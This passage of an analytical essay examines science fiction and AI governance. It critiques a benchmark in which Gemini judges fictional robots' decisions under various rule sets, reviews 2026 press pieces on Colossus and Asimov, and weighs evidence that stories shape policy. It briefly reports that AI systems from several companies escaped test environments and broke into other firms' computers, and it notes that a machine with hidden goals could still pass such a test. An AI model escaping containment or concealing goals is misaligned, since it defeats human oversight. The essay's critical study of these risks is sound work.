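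The model worked entirely from memory and made mistakes. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks humanity because it sees people as a threat to itself, but in the model's version Skynet wants to save the planet. The researchers reply that a test needs hard choices more than accurate plots. That is reasonable for a test of machines, but the mistakes make the collection a poor source on what science fiction contains.

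The main scores come from a much smaller set. Three people marked 264 answers to 51 questions as desirable or undesirable, and all three agreed on 189. Those 189 answers come from six works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Nick Bostrom's non-fiction book *Superintelligence*. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the same answers, sometimes with a list of rules called a constitution. In a second round, they told it to swap its ideas of good and bad.

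| What they compared with the human verdicts | Agreement | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The fictional machines' own decisions | 21.2% | – |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with one line about doing what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws as it had amended them once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
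| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction and amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues stress the rise from 79.4 to 95.8 per cent, or from 150 to 181 correct answers out of 189. A single line about humanity's good brings the number to 172, so most of the gain doesn't require science fiction. Part of the gain may come from a change in the question rather than from the rules. The researchers asked the model whether an answer was desirable when it had no constitution, and whether the answer broke the rules when it had one, which they consider easier.

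The long list of rules does better in the second round. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" means the same to a model that has swapped good and bad, but "best for humanity" depends on those ideas. However, the list runs to more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so few of the officials relying on this constitution would read it.

The comparison with the fictional machines is less encouraging than it looks. Writers need something to go wrong, so they show the day the computer kills the crew and leave out the days it ran the ship properly. This makes the fictional machines' score of 21.2 per cent easy to beat. The unanimous answers are also likely to be the clearest ones, and the model already knew the stories.

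The results show that Gemini could usually recognise which actions three people would approve of, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with real power. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that their data challenge the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. That doesn't follow, because a machine with bad aims could also know which answer people want. Multivac, for example, would probably have scored very well while it was planning its own destruction. The paper itself lists deception and hidden goals among the ways a model's behaviour could still go wrong.

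The benchmark also leaves out what an official should do when the machine gives an order without reasons. It covers only what the machine should do.

### Colossus and Asimov in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* published *La IA y un libro que anticipó (casi) todo* ("AI and a book that foresaw (almost) everything"). The book is *Colossus*. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, prompted the article. Coxon warned that AI was improving itself faster than people were learning to control it.

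La Nación finds three parallels with the present. Colossus pursues a legitimate aim, peace, in a way nobody foresaw. Forbin thinks he understands his machine until it does things he never imagined. And a race between two powers makes everyone hurry, though today's race is with China and between private companies.

The parallel about the race is the strongest. The novel fits less well with other news of that year, in which AI systems from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' computers. Colossus never had to break in, because a president gave it control of the missiles. Vulcan 3, with its secret weapons, would be a closer match.

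A day later, the science magazine Nautilus published *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), which calls the Zeroth Law a "doomsday clause" because a robot that puts humanity first can justify atrocities against some people. Its main example is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a computer sends an army of robots into the streets and people know they are under attack. The article doesn't discuss the Machines in Asimov's 1950 story, which follow a similar principle but do no more harm than ruining a few careers. The Machines are a more troubling example for an official because he might never notice what they were doing.

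Ed Finn, who founded a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, wrote *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in response to the break-ins. He describes a "new deference to black boxes" that people sometimes treat as infallible gods, and cites an experiment in which people simulating drone strikes were likely to change their minds about a target when an AI disagreed with them. The result is worrying, but unlike the Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have followed a human adviser just as readily.

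Finn also thinks that the people who build AI misread the fiction they like. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, referred to the film *Her* when he introduced a new version of ChatGPT, and researchers make nervous jokes about creating Skynet. These examples show that builders use stories to talk about their work, but not that any story changed what they built.

### Evidence that the stories change anything

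Writers often claim that stories about AI influence research and debate. Cave and Dihal write that ideas about AI, even ones far removed from the technology, can influence how people develop, use and regulate it. In *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge article, Beth Singler says that the stories directly influence AI researchers and their work. According to *Nautilus*, Asimov's Laws play a major role in discussions of AI ethics.

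The evidence usually offered for the stories' influence is that someone has mentioned one. Kanta Dihal points out in the Cambridge article that a 100-page US Navy report refers to Asimov's Laws, which she finds "slightly terrifying" because he invented them as a storytelling device. But writers can mention a rule in order to reject it. The mention would be evidence of influence only if it came with a decision that the navy would otherwise have made differently.

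A similarity between a law and an earlier story is weak evidence that the story influenced it. Nautilus notes that new laws in the European Union and California require companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with a bot, and that the Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov gave robots a similar rule in 1974. Legislators could easily have thought of this rule without having heard of Dilov, since people dislike being fooled.

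*Scary Robots* surveyed members of the public who had heard of AI, asking them to evaluate eight claims taken from Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears. Such a survey can show how many people share a fear, but not where they got it. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held four workshops in 2017 and 2018 on the limits of the usual stories about AI and published the findings for journalists and officials, among others. This is good evidence that experts think the stories matter.

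"Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI", a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that people who were told a chatbot had caring motives found it more trustworthy than people who were told the same chatbot was manipulative. A novel may not affect readers in the way a one-sentence description does, and the effect the paper found may fade within a day. Still, if one sentence can change how people judge a chatbot, it would be surprising if a lifetime of films had no effect.

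Stories may also affect AI systems directly. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, and Finn argues that stories about what AI might be therefore shape what it becomes. *AI 2027* likewise says that the genre's clichés show up in the behaviour of real systems. Finn reports that Anthropic has trained some models on stories about AI assistants that give sound advice in ethically difficult situations. This kind of influence is easier to test than influence on voters, because a company can train two versions of a model, one with the stories and one without, and compare them.

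The film *WarGames* (1983) is the best-documented case of one of these stories affecting policy. According to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. A week later, the general told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

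Reagan's question about *WarGames* concerned the teenager who breaks into a military computer, but the film is also about deference to that computer. It opens with a drill in which a missile officer won't turn his key, and the military responds by replacing such officers in the silos with the computer.
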